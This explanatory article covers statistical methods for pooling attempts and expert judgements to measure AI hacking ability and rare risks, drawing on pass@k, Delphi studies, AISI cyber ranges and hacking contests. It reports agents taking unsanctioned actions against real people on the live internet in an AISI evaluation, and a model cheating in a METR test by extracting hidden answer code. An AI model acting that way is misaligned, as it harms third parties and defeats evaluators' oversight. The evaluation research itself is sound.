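# Pooling independent attempts and judgements to measure hidden abilities and estimate catastrophic risk

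## What it means to pool judgements and attempts

Pooling means combining several independent attempts or judgements into one result. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to estimate two things they cannot learn from a single observation. One is the most an AI system can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended computer. The other is the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, such as a cyberattack that leaves a whole country without electricity for weeks.

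The most a system can do is hard to measure because failure is weak evidence that it can't do something. A system that tries to break into a test machine and gives up may lack the skill, but it may also have run out of time, lacked a tool, misread a badly worded instruction or started by looking in the wrong place. One verified success is enough to show that it has the skill.

The probability of an unprecedented disaster is hard to measure because nobody can check an estimate against a known answer. Suppose a specialist puts the chance of the blackout at 1% a year. Ten years without one would not refute her, because the chance of that is about 90% if she is right. Ten such years would not refute a colleague who says 0.01% either, although the two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

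### Ceilings and central estimates

A system can perform below its ability for many reasons but cannot perform above it, so repeated attempts can only err by underestimating the ability. The best result is therefore the one to use when measuring ability. If a system breaks into the test machine once in fifty attempts, it can break into the machine. The average of those attempts, 2%, measures how reliably the system succeeds on one try, which matters to somebody who wants to use it for daily work. The best result is more relevant to somebody worried about an attacker willing to try fifty times.

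Experts' judgements can be too high or too low, so if the panel knows anything about the risk, the true probability probably lies somewhere among its answers. The analyst therefore wants a central estimate, such as the mean or the median (the middle answer when they are ranked). The highest answer tends to rise as more experts join, whatever the real risk is. The best result of many attempts also rises with the number of attempts, but only up to the ceiling.

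Pooling for a maximum works only if somebody can verify the best result and luck could not have produced it. Fifty random guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options will almost certainly include a correct one, so a correct answer among them is not evidence of ability. Security researchers avoid this problem by using capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, a format from hacking competitions in which solving a challenge reveals a hidden string, the flag, that proves success. In a typical challenge, the contestant breaks into a deliberately weak website and copies the flag from its database. Nobody guesses a long random string by chance, though a contestant may still cheat by finding a published copy.

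A central estimate can be made without such a check, so it can be used for disasters that have not occurred, but nobody learns directly how good the estimate was.

### Terms for attempts and for judgements

*Latent ability* is what a system could do under good conditions, whether or not a given test shows it. A model that finds a software flaw on its fourth attempt, with nothing changed in between, already had the ability during the three failures. The conditions include the *harness*, which is the software, prompts and tools that let an AI model act on a task. A simple harness runs the model's commands in a computer's terminal and returns the output to the model.

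"Elicitation" has two senses in this field. *Capability elicitation* means getting an AI system to perform as well as it can on a task. For example, an engineer might add a debugger to the harness, double the time limit, run the test again and look for the best run. *Expert elicitation* is a fixed procedure for getting numerical judgements from specialists. For example, an organiser might ask twenty security researchers, each in private, for the yearly probability of the blackout, and then look for the middle of their answers.

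Researchers can use both kinds of work to measure *uplift*, the increase in an actor's chance of success, or in a risk, caused by access to an AI system. If a criminal group's attack would succeed 2% of the time without a model and 5% of the time with one, the uplift is three percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. Studies report uplift in either form, and the two give very different impressions when the starting figure is small.

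Small probabilities are often easier to compare in log-odds. The *odds* of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1−*p*), and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11, and log-odds of about −2.2. For 1% the log-odds are about −4.6, and for 0.1% they are about −6.9. On a chart of percentages, 1% and 0.1% look almost identical, but in log-odds they are about as far apart as 10% and 1%, which reflects the tenfold difference in risk in each case.

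*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it rains about one time in ten. Calibration describes a long run of forecasts, not a single one. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, such as a retired accountant who finishes near the top year after year on questions about elections, wars and prices.

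Tournaments need a way to keep score, and the usual one is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. (Brier's original form also counted the squared error on the non-event, which doubles every value.) Suppose one of ten events happens, and a forecaster gave each of them 10%. The nine non-events contribute 0.01 each and the one event contributes 0.81, so the score is 0.90/10 = 0.09. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Saying 1% every time would have scored 0.098, slightly worse than 10%, because the single miss adds so much to the total. A forecaster who could tell the events apart, and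 gave 60% to the one that happened and 5% to the rest, would have scored 0.018. The Brier score thus rewards discrimination as well as calibration, but it can't be calculated until the outcomes are known.

### From juries to bombing requirements

The mathematical case for pooling judgements goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet argued that if jurors err independently and each is right more often than wrong, their majority is more reliable than a single juror. The best-known early data came from a cattle show more than a century later.

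In *Vox Populi* (1907), Francis Galton analysed the entries to a weight-guessing competition at the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the closest guesses won prizes. Galton discarded thirteen defective or illegible cards, leaving 787. He thought the data were excellent because the fee deterred jokers, the prizes made people try, and the judgements were "uninfluenced by oratory". He treated each guess as a vote and chose the median as the crowd's estimate, since a majority would have rejected any other figure as too high or too low. The published median was 1,207 lb and the ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%. Half of the guesses were either more than about 2.4% above the median or more than about 3.7% below it.

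Those figures contain small mistakes. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found that the true median was 1,208 lb and the true weight 1,197 lb, so the median was 11 lb too high. The mean was also 1,197 lb, exactly the corrected weight. Galton reported the mean after a reader named Hooker wrote to the journal *Nature* to ask for it, but he apparently didn't notice that it was closer to the ox's weight than his median was.

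This result does not show that the mean is the better rule. Wallis treats Plymouth as a one-off exercise, and an exact hit in a single contest is partly due to luck. The mean was lower than the median because the low guesses strayed further from the middle than the high ones, and on this occasion the lower figure was more accurate.

The entrants' expertise was disputed from the start. Galton supposed that the average competitor was about as well equipped to judge an ox as the average voter is to judge most political questions. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that such contests were very popular in Cornwall and that he suspected the great majority of entrants were butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle, and whose work included estimating the meat on a living animal. He gave no count, and entrants had to give only their names, addresses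 and estimates on the cards. But if he was right, the contest was closer to an expert panel than its reputation as a success for the ordinary crowd suggests.

The cards also illustrate the difference between a maximum and a central estimate. According to Wallis, exactly one competitor wrote 1,197 lb. That card was the best result in the pool, but it was useless as a forecast because nobody could distinguish it from the other 786 until the carcass was weighed. In a hacking contest, a flag identifies the winning attempt at once. Without such a marker, the middle of the pool is the best estimate anyone can make in advance.

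*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an experiment at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute founded to advise the US Air Force. A panel answered a series of questionnaires, with opinions fed back to it between rounds. According to *Making a risky decision without data to guide you* (Mukherjee, 2017), seven specialists (four economists, an expert on physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer) estimated how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds, they ranged from 167 to 360, and the median had risen from 200 to 276. The original report dates from November 1951 and stayed secret for about ten years, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte!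 Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

The answers were so far apart that the choice between the mean and the median mattered much more than it had at Plymouth. The lowest of the seven first-round answers was 50, the median 200 and the highest 5,000, so the mean cannot have been below about 820, four times the median, and the single answer of 5,000 accounts for most of that. The median is also at least as close to the truth as half the respondents' answers, which *Delphi* (Dalkey, 1967) lists among several truisms about groups. If the truth lies below the median, every answer above the median is further away, and the reverse holds if it lies above. The median can still be far from the truth, since all seven specialists could have been wrong by a factor of ten.

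The highest answer began at a hundred times the lowest and ended at about twice the lowest, but Dalkey wrote that where nobody can confirm the answer, all one can say is that opinions converge. He also described a later RAND exercise on twenty factual questions, in which 23 people saw feedback between rounds and 11 others answered again without it. On all but two questions, the group without feedback converged about as much as the other group, and its answers were as accurate. Some of the convergence in such studies may come from people reconsidering their answers without exchanging any information.

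### What "independent" means

Condorcet's jurors had to err independently, and Galton praised his competitors for having heard no speeches. In both cases the errors must not come from the same source, so that knowing how far one judge missed gives no clue to how far another did. The answers themselves need not be independent, since 787 perfect judges would all have written 1,197 lb.

Separate cards and closed envelopes help because they stop one person's mistake from spreading to the next. Dalkey tested a version of this with ten graduate students, who answered some factual questions by private questionnaire and others in structured discussion. He had expected discussion to do better because people share more information when they talk. The questionnaires did slightly better, though only one of his measures showed a statistically significant difference. He also concluded that the median of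 the discussion groups' private first guesses would have been more accurate than the consensus they reached. With only ten students, these results are suggestive at most.

Answering privately does not remove errors that people already share. Galton suspected that the spread of the guesses he collected was lopsided partly because competitors used only a few methods or formulas. Two farmers who have never met but use the same rule of thumb will miss in the same direction. The RAND specialists gave their first answers anonymously, but they all worked from the same production figures and target lists, so any mistake in those papers went into all seven estimates. Dalkey observed that a group has at least as much misinformation available to it as any of its members, and he thought advocates of groups usually overlooked this.

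Repeated attempts by an AI system can share a source of error in the same way. If the harness lacks a tool that the task requires, fifty runs will all fail for the same reason, and together they provide little more information than the first run alone.

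## How many attempts reveal an ability that one attempt misses

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. If AISI had made only one attempt, it would probably have seen a failure.

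### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, one attempt misses the ability 70% of the time, two attempts both miss it 49% of the time, five all miss it 17% of the time, and ten all miss it 3% of the time. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. If the chance of success is 60%, one attempt misses the ability 40% of the time, and five all miss it only 1% of the time.

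Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of *p*. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with any *p* from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten are compatible with 26% to 88%. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur by chance about 37% of the time. But AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had failed to complete it.

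Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts *pass@k*. The usual way to estimate it from *n* attempts with *c* successes is

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) credits this estimator to Chen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021 for code-writing tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. For the first Mythos result and *k* = 5, the ten attempts form 252 possible groups of five, and 21 of those groups contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

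Putting 3/10 straight into the first formula gives 83%. This shortcut is biased low over many repetitions of the ten-attempt experiment, because underestimating *p* lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The counting formula would average exactly right, but any single estimate from either method can still be wrong. If the true *p* is 0.3, for example, the shortcut's 83% is correct and the counting formula's 92% is too high.

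### What zero successes rule out

AISI also gave Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, ten attempts at The Last Ones, and none of them reached the end. To find the largest *p* that this result allows at 95% confidence, set the chance of ten straight failures to 5% and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^{10}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26$$

So a model that succeeds one time in four could easily produce the same record. For a larger number of attempts, *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

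| Attempts, all failed | Largest success rate still compatible (95%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The finishing counts alone are therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. If the two were equally good, all three successes would come from the same model about 21% of the time. Partial progress, which a pass/fail score leaves out, is more informative. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps.

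The same arithmetic applies to rare, unwanted behaviour. In July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a routine evaluation. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. If every run carried the same 8% risk, a test of ten runs would have had a 43% chance of missing this behaviour.

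### When more attempts don't help

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same *p*. That can be reasonable for one task and one harness, but it fails when an evaluator averages over a set of tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 30%, which the formula converts to a 97% chance of success within ten attempts. But ten attempts at each task will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of the tasks.

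The correct method, which Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, set out, is to compute the chance for each task separately and only then take the average:

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Here *m* is the number of tasks and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the success rate on task *i*. If the rates differ between tasks, averaging them first overestimates the result for more than one attempt.

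The same problem arises on a single task if the harness lacks a necessary tool. Suppose each harness has a 50% chance of lacking the tool, and each run succeeds 60% of the time if the harness has it. Ten runs of one harness then reveal the ability about 50% of the time. Five runs each of two harnesses reveal it 74% of the time, and single runs of ten different harnesses reveal it 97% of the time. These figures assume that the harnesses fail for unrelated reasons, which is optimistic if one team built them all. Open competitions, such as those run by Palisade Research, get more variety by inviting outsiders.

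*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) shows how much a harness can matter. It tested two models on tasks that involve exploiting software vulnerabilities, using two harnesses with the same limit of 2,000 turns. With ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and actions, 97% of one model's runs and 93% of the other's ended early because the model gave a response that stopped the work. ReSum continued past such responses and condensed the earlier history into summaries. With ReSum, the mean capability score rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for a DeepSeek model and from 3.02 to 5.39 for Xiaomi's MiMo. Repeating ReAct would mostly have produced more runs that ended early.

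### Longer attempts

An evaluator can also allow more tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, for each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On that evidence, if an evaluator divided 100 million tokens into ten equal attempts, all ten would fail, while a single attempt with all 100 million might succeed.

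AISI and the security company Irregular compared token budgets on shorter hacking tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, so the main expense comes from running many tasks several times each. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar pattern for seven models on the two simulated networks, with no plateau in the range tested.

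Whether one long attempt beats many short ones depends on why the short ones fail. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. Those 50 million tokens would also allow 25 short attempts. If the model had a 5% chance of solving each task on every attempt, the 25 attempts would solve 72% of the tasks. If it only ever solved the same 5% of tasks, they would still solve 5%. AISI's results on the hardest tasks are closer to the second case.

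In AISI's tests, a low token limit also made progress look slower, because newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones did. AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. But on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit.

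### Forecasting rare successes from small samples

Companies may want to know what a model will do in a million attempts when they can afford only a hundred. Kazdan and colleagues start from the observation that tasks differ in difficulty, and they describe the spread of success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They choose the α and β that best explain the observed successes and failures. The expected share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts is then

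$$\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where *B* is a standard mathematical function. If all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally common (α = β = 1), this share is 1/(*k* + 1), so 10% of tasks remain unsolved after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every task had a success rate of 50%, only about 0.2% would remain after 9. Unsolved tasks disappear slowly in the first case because the hard ones make up more and more of what is left.

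Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on programming problems, competition mathematics and harmful requests that a model should refuse. The data included 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems. They fitted their forecasts to small samples and compared them with the success rates in the full set. Their method was more accurate than the alternatives, one of which often predicted success rates above 100%. It also allocated more attempts to the problems with the fewest successes, because results on easy problems help little in forecasting success rates after thousands of attempts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) adds a prediction of each question's difficulty and uses the beta curve only for the variation that this prediction doesn't explain.

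These forecasts depend heavily on the assumed curve. If each task is tried only once, a set where every task has a 30% success rate and a set where half have 60% and half have zero both give 30% successes, and adding a million more tasks would not distinguish them. Trying each task twice would, because both attempts succeed on 9% of tasks in the first set and 18% in the second. Singh and Singh prove more generally that, with *n* attempts per task, the pooled counts determine pass@k up to *k* = *n*, but usually leave a range of possible values for larger *k*, however many tasks there are.

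A small number of attempts can leave a wide range of estimates for how many problems would stay unsolved after many more. Singh and Singh used 128 mathematics problems that the model Llama-3-70B had attempted 10,000 times each. With 16 attempts per problem and no other sampling error, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to between 3.1% and 3.2%. On a set of school mathematics problems, a beta forecast predicted that about 0.001% would remain unsolved, when the data implied about 0.2%. Nearly all of that 0.2% came from one problem out of 127, with a success rate of 13 in 10,000, which the fitted curve missed. This is a serious weakness if the evaluator is worried about rare successes.

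### Estimating what nobody has found

Two older statistical methods estimate how much a search has missed. One is capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, then catch a second batch and see how many already have marks.

Suppose two security teams search the same program for flaws. Team A finds 20, team B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team B found half of team A's flaws. If the teams searched independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, team B probably found about half of all the flaws, so the total is about 30:

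$$\hat N=\frac{20\times 15}{10}=30$$

The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about 5 remain unfound. This estimate is unstable when few flaws appear on both lists. If only 8 had appeared on both, the estimated total would be about 37, and about 10 would remain unfound.

The main weakness of this method is that it assumes the two teams work independently. If both teams ran the same automatic scanner, they would find the same easy flaws, so the overlap would be large and the estimate too low. If they divided the program between them, the overlap would be close to zero and the estimate far too high. An evaluator can apply the method to a model by using two harnesses in place of the teams and counting solved tasks instead of flaws. But two harnesses around the same model will tend to solve the same easy tasks, so the estimate will probably be too low.

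The Good-Turing method, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. It divides the number of things seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose an agent breaks into a test network 100 times, using a weak password 60 times, an unpatched server 35 times and five other routes once each. The chance that the next break-in uses a new route is about 5/100, or 5%. The reasoning is that five of the 100 break-ins used a route that none of the other 99 used, so each of those five would have been new if it had come last.

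The 5% could come from one undiscovered route or hundreds of very rare ones. It also applies only to more runs of the same kind, so it doesn't predict what the agent would do with better tools.

### False successes

Taking the best of many attempts also selects attempts that only look successful. Suppose an automatic grader wrongly passes one failed run in a hundred. If a model cannot do the task, its average score is too high by one percentage point however many runs there are. But the chance of at least one false success is 10% after ten runs and 63% after a hundred.

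METR, a research non-profit, ran into a severe version of this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June (METR, 2026). METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

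The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the long tasks then had no data. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

A measure based on the single best run would be even more exposed to cheating than METR's estimate, which uses success rates across many tasks. Scoring cheats as failures can also underestimate a model's ability, since the model might have solved the task properly if the shortcut had been closed. Fixing the bug that allowed the shortcut and running the task again addresses this. When successes are rare, a person can read every successful run before counting it.

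### Doing it once and doing it reliably

A model with a 30% success rate will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, but on all five only 0.2% of the time. AISI reports these separately as *reach* (the hardest tasks a model can solve) and *reliability* (how consistently it solves them).

In a long attack, a small gain in reliability per step can greatly increase the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a 30% chance of finishing would require a success rate of 96.3% per step, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry them, so these figures are only a guide.

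Best-of-many reasoning also assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. That was true in AISI's tests, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Suppose each failed attempt has a 50% chance of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out. With *p* = 0.3, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls from near certainty to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. The success rate on each attempt therefore matters much more against a defended target than on an undefended test range.

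### When to stop trying

A model's success rate depends on its harness and budget, so an evaluator can nearly always find a way to raise it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says this problem has no clear boundary, and cites a case where tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. At the extreme, an evaluator could train the model on the solution, but that would teach it the ability instead of measuring it.

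Google DeepMind's paper suggests that evaluators make as much effort as a motivated attacker would. It says that going further than any likely attacker, to be safe, is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, but it leaves the right amount open. Evaluators also can't copy every attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability, notes that a state might have a private database of vulnerabilities. It proposes setting the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin for what testing misses.

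Irregular proposes a more practical guide, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Ten runs at $10 each with two successes cost $50 per success. As the budget per run grows, this figure should fall at first because more runs reach the end. It should later rise because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget that gives the lowest cost per success is reasonable for a typical task. This method can't guide the budget for tasks that no run has solved, because the cost per success is then undefined.

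AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model's performance has stopped rising with more compute. This method suits hard tasks better, but a flat curve may reflect the harness rather than the model. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, most ReAct runs ended before reaching their turn limit, so raising it would have made little difference to them, yet ReSum got further with the same model.

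### Inferring ability from results on many tasks

Another approach is to estimate ability from the pattern of successes and failures over many tasks of known difficulty. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare this to the high jump in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. An athlete's 85% success rate is little help in predicting her next jump unless we know the heights, but if we know she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three.

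A common statistical version gives the system an ability *a* and the task a difficulty *d* on the same scale:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(a-d)}}$$

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and *s* controls how sharply it changes on either side. With *s* = 2, a system one unit above the task's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a system one unit below succeeds 12% of the time. A time horizon is a simple case that measures difficulty by human working time.

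In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model use written rubrics to rate the demands of 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. They then used the results of 15 language models to build an ability profile of each. In their example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is lower than the task's second demand. They found that the demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on the text alone, especially for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

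Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems using a different set of 18 capabilities. They first tested whether the method could recover abilities that they had set themselves in artificial agents. They acknowledge that having a language model rate the questions used to test language models may be circular. They consider the danger limited because people wrote the rubrics and because earlier work found that such ratings agreed well with those of human experts.

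A profile can indicate that a system is likely to manage a dangerous task that nobody has tested, and it requires far fewer attempts at that task than a search for a rare success. But it gives only a prediction, whereas a captured flag is direct proof. Flaws in the underlying tests also affect the profile. If every test used a harness that stopped too early, all the ability estimates would be too low, and adding more questions would not correct them.

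## Open competitions and bounties for measuring AI hacking ability

In 2024, researchers showed that earlier scores on two benchmarks had badly underestimated AI models' hacking ability. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 had reported scores of 5% and 24% on two groups of tasks involving memory errors in software. When Google's Project Naptime let a model work in steps with tools such as a debugger, the model scored 100% and 76%. On InterCode-CTF, a set of challenges at about high-school level, researchers raised the score from 40% to 92% in five weeks. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reached 95% with a simple prompting strategy, according to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025).

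The models in these episodes are long out of date, but evaluators still can't tell from a low score alone whether the model or the harness caused it. OpenAI's own tests put GPT-5 slightly below its predecessor o3 on hacking challenges. XBOW (2025), which sells an automated hacking agent, argued that those tests missed how much a good harness adds. XBOW had a commercial interest in saying so, but the events of 2024 make its argument plausible.

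Palisade proposed that evaluators invite outsiders to build harnesses and pay whoever does best. This pools attempts by taking the best result. Harnesses from different teams are less likely to all lack the same tool than repeated runs of one harness.

### Palisade's two contests

Palisade tried this in March 2025 by opening tracks for AI agents at two contests on Hack The Box, a security training platform. "AI vs Humans" lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The prize pool was $7,500, and anyone could enter an agent. Palisade also invited AI hacking startups, but they declined.

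A small, varied group of teams entered. Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, entered CAI, an open-source agent framework that grew out of doctoral research. Palisade entered a lightly modified version of Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding agent. Anthropic entered its model Claude, and a few other teams also took part.

Palisade counted seven agents, four of which solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Hack The Box counted eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 and a sixth 18, so the counts appear to differ by one successful team. No agent solved the remaining challenge. Of about 150 active human teams, 19 solved all 20. Hack The Box ranked the best agent 20th, the highest place possible for a team with 19 solves.

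Speed determined the places below that. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), the Alias team's own rather promotional account, reports that CAI captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. CAI won $750 as the fastest agent. Anthropic finished 30th with the same number of solves, partly because the researcher in charge was moving house and started Claude 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have come 22nd, and first among the AI teams, if it had started on time. The gap between 22nd and 30th place is therefore no evidence of which challenges Claude could solve.

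The other contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was much larger and harder for the agents. It had 18,369 people in 8,129 teams and 62 challenges, some with more than one flag. CAI solved 20 challenges, the most of any agent. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say they stopped it after three of the 72 hours, when it was in 22nd place, and it had fallen to 859th by the end. CAI could therefore have solved more than 20 challenges if it had kept running, and its final rank is mostly a result of the decision to stop.

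Palisade gives two percentages for each contest, one relative to all registered teams and one relative to active teams. In AI vs Humans, 20th place is in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the roughly 160 teams that solved at least one challenge. In Cyber Apocalypse, 859th place is in roughly the top 10% of registered teams and the top 21% of active ones, which implies that about 4,000 teams were active. The percentage of active teams is more informative because it excludes teams that never took part. But active teams still include people who played for an hour and left, so neither percentage shows how the agents compare with professional hackers.

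### One hour of human work

The human entrants also gave Palisade a way to measure difficulty. It applied METR's time-horizon method. If *t* is the time a task takes people and *h* is the agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, the fitted curve has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{s}}$$

where *s* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and *s* = 1, it would solve 67% of half-hour challenges and 20% of four-hour ones.

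Palisade concluded that agents could reliably solve challenges that take a median human contestant up to an hour. "Reliably" overstates the result for challenges that take close to an hour if the one-hour estimate marks 50% success, as METR's headline figures do. Contest times are also a rough measure of effort. Only teams that solve a challenge have a solving time, so the times for hard challenges come from the strongest teams and understate how long a typical contestant would need. Breaks and sleep, however, inflate the recorded times.

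The estimate is also out of date. AISI's 2026 figure for the strongest models is about 14 hours at 80% success, which leaves little doubt that they have passed the one-hour limit. The two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because they come from different tasks and different people.

### Whether the crowd made the difference

Palisade suggests that open contests may effectively complement in-house work. AI vs Humans gives this claim little support, because Palisade's own Claude Code agent also solved 19 challenges, and the outsiders solved none that it had missed.

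Their results still helped check whether the harnesses or the models were the limit. If only one agent had stopped at 19, its harness might have been the reason. Since several separately built agents all missed the same challenge, a limit of the models is more likely, though all the harnesses may have lacked the same tool. Hack The Box guessed that the challenge required inspecting a program while it runs, or that its code was unusually well disguised. Only about 14% of participating human teams solved it. A contest with one challenge left to solve also can't show much difference between a good harness and an excellent one.

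In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 challenges and Palisade's best agent solved 5, but this gap is weaker evidence for the crowd than it seems. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to connect to external machines, which Palisade had not built its harness to do, so only roughly 21 challenges suited it.

An open contest is supposed to catch what an in-house team overlooks, and this one did. The outside team's higher score was closer to the truth. But this doesn't show a contest was the best way to get that score, because Palisade already knew what its harness lacked and might have fixed it with a few days of engineering.

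A fair test would give an in-house team and an open contest the same money, models and time, then compare the challenges each solved, but Palisade did not run one. With so few entrants, the outcome also depended heavily on who happened to enter. In Cyber Apocalypse, the advantage over Palisade was due to one company's agent.

One team can also get varied attempts by running several agents. For their 2025 benchmark, BountyBench, Zhang, Ji and colleagues ran five agents on the same 40 tasks, each of which required exploiting a known software flaw. The weakest agent solved 32.5% of them and the strongest 67.5%. A team that tested only the weakest would have reported less than half the success rate of the strongest.

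### A larger crowd

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 had many more AI entrants. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that 120 AI teams and 958 human teams attempted the same 36 challenges. The best AI team solved 32, and the other 119 AI teams solved only one of the four it missed, bringing the combined total to 33.

AI teams that solved at least one challenge solved an average of 27% of the set, or about 10 challenges. An evaluator who had hired one of these teams at random would probably have seen a score much lower than 32. A large crowd seems useful mainly because it is more likely to include an excellent entrant, and much less because weaker entrants solve challenges that the excellent one misses.

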